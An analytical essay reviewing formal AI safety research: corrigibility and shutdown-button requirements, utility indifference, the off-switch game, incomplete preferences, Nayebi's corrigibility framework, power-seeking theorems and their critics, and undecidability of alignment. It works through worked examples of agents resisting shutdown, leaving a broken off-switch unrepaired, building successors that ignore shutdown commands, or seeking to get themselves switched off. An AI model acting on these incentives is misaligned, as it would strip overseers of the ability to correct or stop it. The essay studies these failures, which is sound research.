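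Logical inductors trust their future beliefs. If an inductor is asked how probable a statement is, given that it will consider the statement more than 95% likely at a certain later time, it answers at least 95%, even if it now thinks the statement improbable. This holds approximately, and only after the inductor has run for long enough. The principle "if I prove it, it is true" is replaced by "if I am confident of it, it is probably true". Stuart Armstrong, another researcher in agent foundations, had noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

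Garrabrant and colleagues could not use the most obvious definition of self-trust, under which an agent that learns its exact future probability for a statement adopts it. Suppose the statement is "my future probability for this statement will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false, so an agent that knew this should give it a probability near zero. The theorem therefore uses a version of self-trust that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes as giving an agent only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. If the inductor learns only that its future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the statement a probability of roughly 0.5.

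This is a proof-generated definition in Lakatos's sense, since a counterexample broke the first version and the new condition rules it out. It also has a real-world justification, because nobody knows their own future beliefs with unlimited precision.

So the definition of trust changed with the tool. In one respect it moved closer to the original worry, because people can accept a successor that is very probably safe. But it also became narrower, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked about the actions of another agent, while the theorem about logical inductors concerns an agent's own later beliefs about mathematical statements, and a successor with accurate beliefs can still have terrible goals. The theorem also applies only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

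### Not wanting to change the successor

Demski and colleagues gave another definition based on actions, in which one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action you would have committed to before learning anything about your situation.

The simplest of their theorems has a short proof. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is another that looks the same from outside but involves none. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself today so that it turns left tomorrow could instead pretend to rewire itself and turn left tomorrow anyway. If only outward behaviour affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent chooses everything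 it will ever do in a single calculation and has no later decision to trust.

Their more realistic agent makes each choice separately, which can give it a reason to modify itself. Suppose someone offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and tells it that it is now choosing for the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. It would do better to rewrite itself so that it always chooses green.

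To prove that this agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems do not arise and that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation. They also require the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this requirement by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice. The agent may then prefer some modifications, but by no more than the size of its error. It fully trusts itself only if it learns to make the error vanish.

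Defining trust as not wanting to modify a successor is closer to what people mean by the word than defining it as being able to prove theorems about the successor. But this definition concerns stability, and the theorems hold whatever the agent's goals are, so an agent that wanted to harm people would keep that goal as steadily as a benevolent agent would keep its own. Demski and colleagues hope that similar theorems about humans judging whether to trust an AI system will help people work out which properties are worth preserving, though they expect even their next results to be "woefully unrealistic".

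They also apply the definition to an AI system's trust in humans. A system that trusts humans in this sense is content to let them act as they choose, including when they change it or switch it off.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

An agent that maximises a measure of success, called its utility, can usually achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a motive to resist shutdown. Theorems on power-seeking are attempts to make this tendency precise. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with attempts to correct it despite such motives.

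"Corrigibility" begins with an informal list of requirements. A corrigible agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. It should also preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

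Since they could not formalise all this, they turned to a toy problem about an agent with a shutdown button. They asked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
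5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

None of the five mentions repairing a broken button, so the concern had narrowed before anyone attempted a proof. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves, and that nobody should expect to attach such buttons to real agents.

### Paying for indifference

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to running and 1 to shutting down. If it is sure that someone is about to press the shutdown button, it will give up as much as 9 units of utility to prevent that. If it thinks there is an even chance, it will give up as much as 4.5.

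A remedy called utility indifference compensates the agent for being switched off. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced it with the example of a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of misbehaviour. A clever system would try to take control of the detonator unless it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

Here the right compensation is 9, which makes shutdown worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as running. The agent still has a motive to block the button if the compensation is lower, and has a motive to get someone to press it if the compensation is higher. At 12, for example, shutdown would be worth 13, and an agent that could not reach the button might misbehave on purpose so that people would switch it off.

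The agent's prospects keep changing, so Soares and colleagues recalculate the compensation for each action a:

compensation(a) = expected value if nobody presses − expected value if somebody presses.

The agent receives this on top of the ordinary value of shutdown, so its total equals its expected value if nobody presses the button, whether or not anyone does. The agent therefore chooses as if it believed nobody will press the button.

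This removes the agent's motive to sacrifice value to block the button, but also any motive to keep the button working. Suppose the button is broken and repairing it would lose the agent 0.01 in value. Under the shutdown goal, the value is 0 if someone presses the button and the agent keeps running. In a separate case, the agent can gain 0.01 by building machines that ignore shutdown commands, but the value of doing so under the shutdown goal is −1,000 if someone presses the button.

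| Choice | Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button broken | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Repair it | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Build machines that ignore it | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The agent leaves the button broken and builds the machines. The compensation cancels every loss that occurs only when somebody presses the button, however large, so the agent will always accept such a loss to save 0.01. Soares and colleagues proved this in general, which means utility indifference fails the fourth requirement. It also falls short of its own aims. *Utility indifference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, lists among them that the AI system should want to preserve the switch.

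A stranger failure arises when the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected payoff is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the value of the unpressed case is 10. The compensation raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. More generally, the agent has a motive to get itself shut down after any bad news, which violates the third requirement. If people usually press the button after what the agent considers good news, it has a motive to stop them, which violates the second requirement.

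These results show that the formal exercise was useful because it exposed a conflict between two instructions that sound compatible. "Pursue your normal goal until someone presses the button" conflicts with "make sure your successors obey the button" as soon as obedience requires any sacrifice of the normal goal. Soares and colleagues asked how many resources an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour, and noted that "at all costs" is a bad answer because the agent might use up valuable resources checking the button repeatedly. When their method failed to meet the requirements, they kept the requirements and reported that the problem was still open, which is not what one would expect under a streetlight effect.

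### Deferring to someone who knows better

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a machine accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose it thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which. Acting is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action only if it is good.

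This machine also has a reason to repair a broken switch. Without a working switch, it can get at most 2, so it would give up as much as 4 for the repair.

But the machine's incentive to wait depends on how uncertain it is and how good the person's judgement is. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, and the machine is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5, so the machine bypasses the switch. If its confidence comes from a programming error, this is a situation in which people need the switch to work.

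Soares and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty. They imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would study which drugs work best, and would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the game, a machine learns a person's goals by working with them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should be a last resort, so it should work even if the programmers made serious errors in specifying the rest of the system. It recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could rigorously verify.

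The off-switch game thus keeps the requirement that the agent should not block the button, but only while the agent believes that people know better. The proof needs this condition because it works by showing that the person's information is valuable to the agent. The game has no successors, so the fourth requirement does not arise. In a version where both players see only part of the situation, giving the person more information can make the agent less willing to wait, a result Nayebi (2025) cites in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

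### Refusing to compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives up a different assumption, that an agent must, like any utility maximiser, either prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time.

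An agent can lack a preference between two outcomes without being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will prefer whichever outcome gets a bonus of 0.01, but an agent that has no preference because it does not compare the outcomes will still have none. Similarly, someone torn between two careers is usually still torn after a tiny pay rise in one of them.

When the agent does not know how long it will run, it compares its options separately for each possible shutdown time. It rejects an option that is worse for some of these times and better for none. Suppose that blocking the shutdown button reduces the value the agent gets by 0.5. If it shuts down early anyway, it gets 0.5 instead of 1, and if it runs for the full time, it gets 9.5 instead of 10. The agent therefore does not block the button, even though blocking makes a long run more likely. Designers do not have to calculate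 how much to compensate it for being shut down, because it needs no compensation.

But spending 0.01 to repair a broken button also makes both cases slightly worse, so this agent leaves it broken. The coin problem can also return if an arm presses the button after tails, because the long runs that remain all follow heads, and the arm looks like an improvement for that shutdown time.

Thornley keeps the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button, but asks it to pursue its goals competently instead of maximising a utility function. His short statement of the problem does not mention successors. He dropped utility maximisation because of his earlier theorems, which show that agents meeting a few ordinary-looking conditions will often try to influence the button. This resembles Lakatos's method of finding the assumption that causes the trouble and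 revising it. People care whether an agent is useful and lets them switch it off, and few would mind if it could not rank every pair of outcomes.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead drops the third requirement and proposes giving the agent shutdown as its goal. If such an agent escapes human control and reaches its off-button, it presses the button, so a dangerous new ability leads to shutdown instead of harm. The obvious worry, as with excessive compensation, is that the agent will manipulate people into switching it off, but the article argues that this problem is not so serious.

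### Corrigible by construction

Nayebi claims to meet all five requirements with a framework that people could implement. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

- U₁ rewards waiting for permission before acting.
- U₂ penalises changes in the chance that the off-switch works.
- U₃ rewards making only true statements.
- U₄ penalises actions that affect what the agent could achieve on a range of other goals, as a way of discouraging irreversible effects.
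- U₅ is the value of the task.

The weights α₁ to α₅ ensure that safety always takes priority. U₁ is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so failing to wait costs 2α₁. If the task value lies between −B and B, the most that lies, side effects and the task could bring in is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The agent therefore always waits if

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

Nayebi also proved that in a single round, small errors in learning the utilities cause only a proportionally small chance of failure. This is useful because real systems would have to learn them from data.

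The central result is less informative, because the agent's main reward is for waiting and the theorem is that it waits. This resembles the sarcastic suggestion in Lakatos's classroom to define a polyhedron as anything that satisfies Euler's formula. Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent that works until someone presses the button, not one that asks permission before every action. The rules of the game make the agent obey the person's answer, since it stops whenever either player chooses "off".

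Nayebi's definition of a working switch counts every switch as working, even one with a cut wire. A switch works if the agent, having waited and received the answer "off", ends up in a shutdown state. But he defines the shutdown states to include every state that results from waiting and receiving that answer, so U₂ is always zero. One could repair the definition by listing the states in which the agent has really stopped. But then an action that a person approves might damage the switch, and the theorem's claim that the agent leaves it intact would need another argument. With the repaired definition, the agent would also lose utility by mending a broken switch, because U₂ penalises any change in whether the switch works.

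The fourth requirement holds by assumption, because Nayebi defines the action of creating a successor so that the successor inherits the same five utilities. Soares and colleagues, however, worried about agents that can choose what to build.

They had also considered adding penalties for deception and for blocking the button, but thought the approach generally unsatisfactory. They compared it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. An agent that still has a motive to mislead people will look for ways that the definition of deception does not cover. Nayebi's definition of truthfulness leaves such gaps because it requires only that every statement be true. An agent can satisfy it by saying nothing, or by mentioning only the facts in favour of its plan.

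Nayebi proved that no program can always decide whether an agent altered by hackers will ever misbehave. Given any program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops, and Turing showed that no general method can decide whether programs stop. So Nayebi limits the question to a fixed number of steps and states that a fast randomised test can then answer it. But he defines an agent as safe only if its chance of misbehaving within those steps is exactly zero. An agent could guess a solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehave only if the guess is right. Deciding whether that agent is safe would require deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every puzzle. A fast test is more plausible if it is allowed to overlook a very small chance of misbehaviour.

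The theorem for many rounds requires the largest change of all. It uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward one round from now counts γ times as much as a reward today. To keep future rewards from outweighing safety, Nayebi assumes that several safety margins all exceed

2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ/(1 − γ).

One of these margins is smaller than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, the sum in brackets is more than 4α₄. The assumption therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. This limit holds for any choice of weights, so widening the gaps between them, as Nayebi suggests when γ is close to 1, does not raise it.

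The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, it multiplies the learning errors by more than a billion.

People worried about shutdown because an agent that values what it could achieve later has a reason to keep running. The agents in this theorem value a reward three rounds away at less than 1/700 of the same reward now, so they would have little reason to resist shutdown.

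## What do theorems on power-seeking and impossibility establish?

Researchers on AI risk have long argued that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Sceptics replied that this projects human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and their theorem is among the best known on the subject.

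### Power as average success

Their agent moves among finitely many states. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, with a reward one step later counting γ times as much. The optimal value V*(s) is the most it can expect to collect from state s onwards. Some philosophers regard power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues adopt this view, treat each reward function as a goal, and average over many of them:

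POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, and it stays forever in whichever room it picks. The rewards for shutdown and for each room are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One such number averages 1/2 and the largest of three averages 3/4, so the shutdown state has power 1/2 and the corridor has power 3/4.

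If the robot optimises only long-run reward (γ = 1), it goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and only one is shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

The tendency is weaker in a robot that discounts the future more heavily, because the reward in the corridor then matters too. The share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 1/9, the limit in Nayebi's theorem for many rounds, the share is under 53%.

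The definition of power does not imply that optimal agents seek it, so a theorem connecting power with optimal behaviour establishes something beyond the definition. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action leading to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

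### What "most" means

The figure of three quarters depends on giving every state the same distribution of rewards. Someone who designed the robot to favour shutdown would choose a different distribution. To avoid relying on such a choice, Turner and colleagues count the ways to rearrange a set of rewards among the states. For example, the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and a room gets it in the other 18. They prove that for every set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown.

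The proof pairs each reward assignment in which shutdown has the highest reward with the assignment made by swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room. After the swap, the robot prefers the first room. No two starting assignments give the same result, so the assignments that favour shutdown cannot be in the majority.

This definition of "most" fits the proof closely because the proof only swaps rewards. But a result about most rewards in this sense doesn't establish how likely a real system is to resist shutdown, which is what people want to know. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

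The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which means that no other way of behaving would earn it more reward.
- It always knows exactly which state it is in (full observability).
- The environment is symmetric enough that the options the agent keeps by avoiding shutdown include a copy of those it gives up.

In the example, a room can stand in for shutdown because each is a single state in which nothing further happens. Such symmetry is common if the agent cares only about the long run. For instance, when a ghost is about to catch Pac-Man, moving towards it leads to one "game over" screen, while moving away leaves thousands of possible endings open. For other values of the discount rate γ, Turner and colleagues say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy.

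"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. It cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and it leaves open when an agent that seeks power in the paper's sense takes power away from others.

### Turner and Ngo on optimal agents

Richard Ngo, another researcher on AI risk, thought it was misguided to study optimal policies at all. In an online exchange with Alexander Turner, he used humans as an example. If the aim is reproductive success, he argued, the best possible arrangement of neurons would probably have people born knowing huge amounts of information, but this doesn't help predict what actual people do.

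Turner replied that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, though he admitted that the proofs cover only simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious tasks. He also argued that theorems about optimal behaviour are strictly easier to prove than theorems about nearly optimal behaviour, and that researchers should understand the optimal case before trying to prove theorems about the nearly optimal one.

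Turner had a better reason for assuming perfect optimality than that it makes theorems easier to prove, which would be a streetlight effect. A simplified model can be useful if its differences from reality matter little to the question. Turner thought this was true of optimality and shutdown, because if people can see that most goals go better when the agent keeps running, an agent cleverer than people can see it too. Theorems about optimal behaviour can rule out some behaviour without predicting exactly what an agent will do. In the same way, a weak chess player can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open the game, but can be confident that he will not allow checkmate in two moves. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligent agent with a certain goal would leave people alone. If people can find a plan that serves the goal better, the agent will not overlook it.

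Ngo answered that some simple models, such as behaviourism, make people understand a subject less well. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computation. He compared such a policy to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill in very simple cases but isn't skill. He also pointed out that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it. Training might tend to produce agents that follow rules, and such agents could earn plenty of reward without ever planning to gain power.

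Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made his own work much less useful. He still finds the theorems interesting, but as statements about agents that plan using internally represented goals, not about optimal policies for a reward function.

The Kasparov argument is a good reply to the complaint that no real agent is perfect, but it does not answer Ngo's point about learned goals, because Kasparov is already trying to win. An optimal agent pursues its reward function by definition, so a theorem about optimal agents cannot show whether training will produce an agent that pursues anything so single-mindedly. The definition made proofs easier but obscured this important question.

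### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. The pairing proof works without it, as long as swapping the rewards also changes what the agent does.

They call this property retargetability. Let θ stand for the settings of a decision procedure, such as the reward function used in training, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement turns every θ that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. Suppose n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice. Then, for any θ, at least n times as many of its rearrangements favour B as favour A. In the robot example, A is shutdown, B is the set of three rooms, and n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

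Many procedures besides maximising reward are retargetable, though always shutting down is not. For example, a robot that picks one of the four end states at random is retargetable because it avoids shutdown three times out of four, whatever the rewards are.

The new condition can also be used to reason about learning. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard for AI because rewards are rare. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it anywhere else. An algorithm that can explore the neighbouring rooms might stay in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, but swapping the two values would make it leave to fetch a sword. Better algorithms therefore seem to be more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that today's agents are harmless because they can't learn the complicated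 steps needed to resist shutdown, and that sufficiently capable agents will tend to seek power.

Turner thus put back part of what he had left out, as one would hope if optimality was a deliberate simplification. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) builds on the new definitions for agents that are optimal on their training data. However, Turner and Tadepalli could not see how to apply their main result to partially observed environments with infinitely many states. They also note that their results are not worrying if an AI system shares human interests, or if people can retarget only its immediate actions and not the outcomes it brings about.

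The first theorem was partly about power, defined as average optimal value. The central theorem of 2022 is more general, but it is only about which of two sets of outcomes an agent chooses from. Even an agent that chooses at random satisfies it, because one set is larger. Treating a choice from the larger set as power-seeking requires an interpretation, which here is that an agent that stays alive keeps more options open.

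### Counting sheep

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that these theorems do little to support the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims, from weakest to strongest: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

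The theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a group of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the robot example, there are twelve possible end states in all, and by the earlier reasoning three quarters of reward functions now favour going there.

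If defenders of the theorem accept this conclusion, they must also accept that there is a very easy way to make AI safe. They can instead reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then they give up the principle that every state counts equally, which the argument about shutdown relied on.

This seems to be the most serious objection, because it shows that "most" depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Another critic made a similar point in an online discussion. If each state includes a log of the agent's past actions, one can arrange for all states to have equal power, even though the environment hasn't really changed. A plausible reply is that real goals distinguish between far more outcomes in the outside world than in Dreamland, since people who train an AI system to cure cancer or make coffee care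 about what happens in hospitals and kitchens. But this reply relies on information about real goals, which the theorem was supposed to do without.

Thorstad also questions whether we can learn anything about an actual agent by rearranging its rewards. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. Training could similarly make some goals much more likely than their rearrangements.

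How far this reassures us depends on how well training works, and he offers little evidence on that. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do. Still, the objection shows that counting rearrangements cannot replace evidence about training.

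### Power without averages

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in instrumental convergence and tries to isolate it with a different definition of power. An agent chooses among lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) to maximise its expected utility. In the simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

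Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by picking its utility function at random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get any given utility, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, which gives it a larger set of lotteries to choose from. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so it is never worse, and for some utility functions an extra lottery is better than anything in the smaller set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is certain to prefer it and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

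Survival fits this definition fairly well. After shutdown, an agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If it could get the same lottery by staying on and doing nothing, staying on gives it at least as much power. This argument compares sets of lotteries instead of counting end states, so splitting shutdown into nine states doesn't affect it.

But few real choices are like this, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore also counts one set as larger if it contains a rearranged copy of the other, much as Turner and colleagues do. This covers more cases, but not all. He proved that no ranking of every possible position by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

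His proof uses a choice between two positions, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table gives the expected utility for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
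|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants to reach the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we cannot tell which position more agents would prefer, so neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts behaviour. This helps explain why the average used by Turner and colleagues sometimes ranks positions in the wrong order, as in the detour. A single number can rank all positions, but it combines kinds of power that different agents value differently.

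Tarsney thinks his positive results matter most for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. The results are much less predictive in a world where even the most powerful agents have rivals and seeking power has serious drawbacks. Gaining power in his sense also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggests, they all have absolute power over the pizza.

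### Safe, trusted and general

Some impossibility theorems seem to rule out safe AI altogether. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
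- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique behind Löb's theorem. Suppose that system A receives a program and reports whether the program always stops. In the simplest case, A always stops and gives the same output for the same input. We can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs "yes", G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops immediately.

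1. If A answered "yes", G would run forever and the answer would be false. Since A is safe, it does not answer "yes".
2. Therefore G stops.
3. People who trust A can take its safety as a premise and follow steps 1 and 2, so they have a proof that G stops.
4. A cannot give this answer. It fails on a problem that people can solve, so it is not an AGI.

In this simple case, the result depends mostly on the word "every" in the definition of AGI, and the proof doesn't need to assume safety or trust. Anyone can run A on G and look at the answer. If A answers "yes", G runs forever and A is wrong. If A answers anything else, G stops and A has failed to report that it stops. So no system of this kind is an AGI by the definition.

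The failure also has little to do with intelligence. A second AI system could correctly report that G stops, because G does the opposite only of what A predicts. A person would fail in the same way on a program that waited for their answer and then did the opposite. If the definition covered nearly every problem instead of every problem, this argument would not rule out a safe, trusted and extremely capable system.

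Safety and trust matter more in the harder versions. Panigrahy and Sharan also cover systems that may never answer, where people can't simply run A and wait. Another version sets a time limit of T steps. People who trust A then have a short proof that a certain program does not stop within the limit, while A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Trust saves people the work of running the program. Relaxing the definition of safety slightly does not help either. Even if a system that answers at random only has to match the true probabilities to within 0.25, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and about which the system always answers "don't know". (This version assumes that the system itself always stops.)

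"Safe" has a very narrow meaning here: a system that answers "don't know" to everything is safe, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict. They write that their result does not prevent a system from being safe, trusted and general under looser interpretations that would be useful in practice, and that a system subject to the theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they suggest that programs that call the AI system itself may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose.

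### Undecidable in general

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits what a verifier can do. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

The argument behind Nayebi's result about hacked agents also applies to other behaviour. One can write a program that launches a missile if and only if some other program halts, so a perfect checker for missile launches would solve the halting problem.

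*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to AGI and concludes that every non-trivial alignment property is undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by diagonalisation. It constructs a model that misbehaves exactly when the verifier classifies it as aligned, so the verifier always misclassifies it.

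Undecidability means that no single method correctly answers every question in an infinite collection, so these results do not rule out verifying a particular AI system. Many individual questions are easy. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can prove that it never launches a missile. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also appeals to Gödel's theorem to argue that a system may be safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it. That is possible, but it does not show that the systems people want to build are among the unprovable cases.

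Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, gave the standard reply in an online debate: people do not have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that can be verified. For example, programmers can use only loops that repeat a fixed number of times, so that their programs always stop. The networks in the verification competitions also perform a fixed number of calculations, which is why Rice's theorem never prevented anyone from proving properties of ACAS Xu.

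The reply is correct, but a decidable question can still take too long to answer. Besides the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a harder case. Checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These results also concern the worst case, and the paper accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

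Developers of current AI systems, however, mostly do not choose designs that are easy to verify. They train large networks for performance and increasingly let them write and run programs. An agent that may run any program brings back the general problem, unless it has to supply a proof with each one. Rice's theorem does not settle the engineering question of whether anyone can build a capable AI system under such restrictions.

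## When has formalisation clarified a safety concept?

Many of the definitions examined so far cover less than their names suggest. The best argument for still looking for formal definitions of safety is that a rough definition fails worst when something clever is working against it. John Wentworth made this argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), and later accused alignment researchers of a streetlight effect.

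### True Names

Wentworth starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to what people want once someone optimises for it. He tells the story of a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, the factory made lumps of steel. Human approval is a similar measure. Things that look good to people usually are good, but a powerful AI system that optimised for approval would find things that look good but aren't.

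Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that any measure will fail under enough pressure, and calls a definition that holds up the True Name of a concept. One example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers make sure the signal has zero correlation with the data inside the device, but an eavesdropper recovers some of the data anyway with more complicated statistics. If the designers had instead ensured zero mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, no analysis of the signal could have recovered any of the data.

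Suppose the secret X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device leaks Y = X². Correlation is a rescaled version of the covariance, which is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 × 2/3 = 0.

Here E stands for the average, and E[X³] is zero because X³ is −1 as often as it is 1. So X and Y are uncorrelated. But an eavesdropper who sees Y can tell whether X is 0, because Y is 0 when X is 0 and 1 otherwise.

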